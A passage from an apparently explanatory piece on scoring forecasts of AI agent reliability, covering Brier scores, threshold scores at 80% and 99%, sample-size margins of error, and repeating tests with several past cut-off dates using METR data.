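The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, would penalize unjustified confidence, with lower scores being better. If a model completes 20% of its long tasks, a forecaster who said 20% would score 0.16 on average, one who said 50% would score 0.25, and one who wrongly extrapolated to 76% would score 0.47.

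Fithian and Nguyen also use scores that each focus on a single level of reliability. At 80%, a forecaster loses 0.8 points for predicting a success rate above 80% on a run that fails, and 0.2 for predicting one below 80% on a run that succeeds. This four-to-one ratio of losses is also the one at which 80% reliability makes it worthwhile to leave an agent alone. At 99%, the losses are 0.99 and 0.01, and this score would show whether either method is safe to use for high-stakes work.

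The number of runs also limits how small a forecasting error can be detected. If an agent passes each of a job's ten stages 90% of the time from a correct start, multiplying gives a forecast of 35% for the whole job. With 50 runs of each stage and 50 of the whole job, the 95% margin of error is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, using the approximation that Peng and colleagues give. That margin is small enough to distinguish a true success rate of 15% from the forecast, but not one of 30%.

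A larger problem is that a year may bring only a handful of new frontier models. These models tend to improve together, so one unexpected jump could determine which method appears to forecast better. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the test with several past cut-off dates. METR's archive already contains much of the data the horizon method needs for this. For the step-level method, researchers would have to rerun old models on tasks with checkpoints while developers still offer access to those models.
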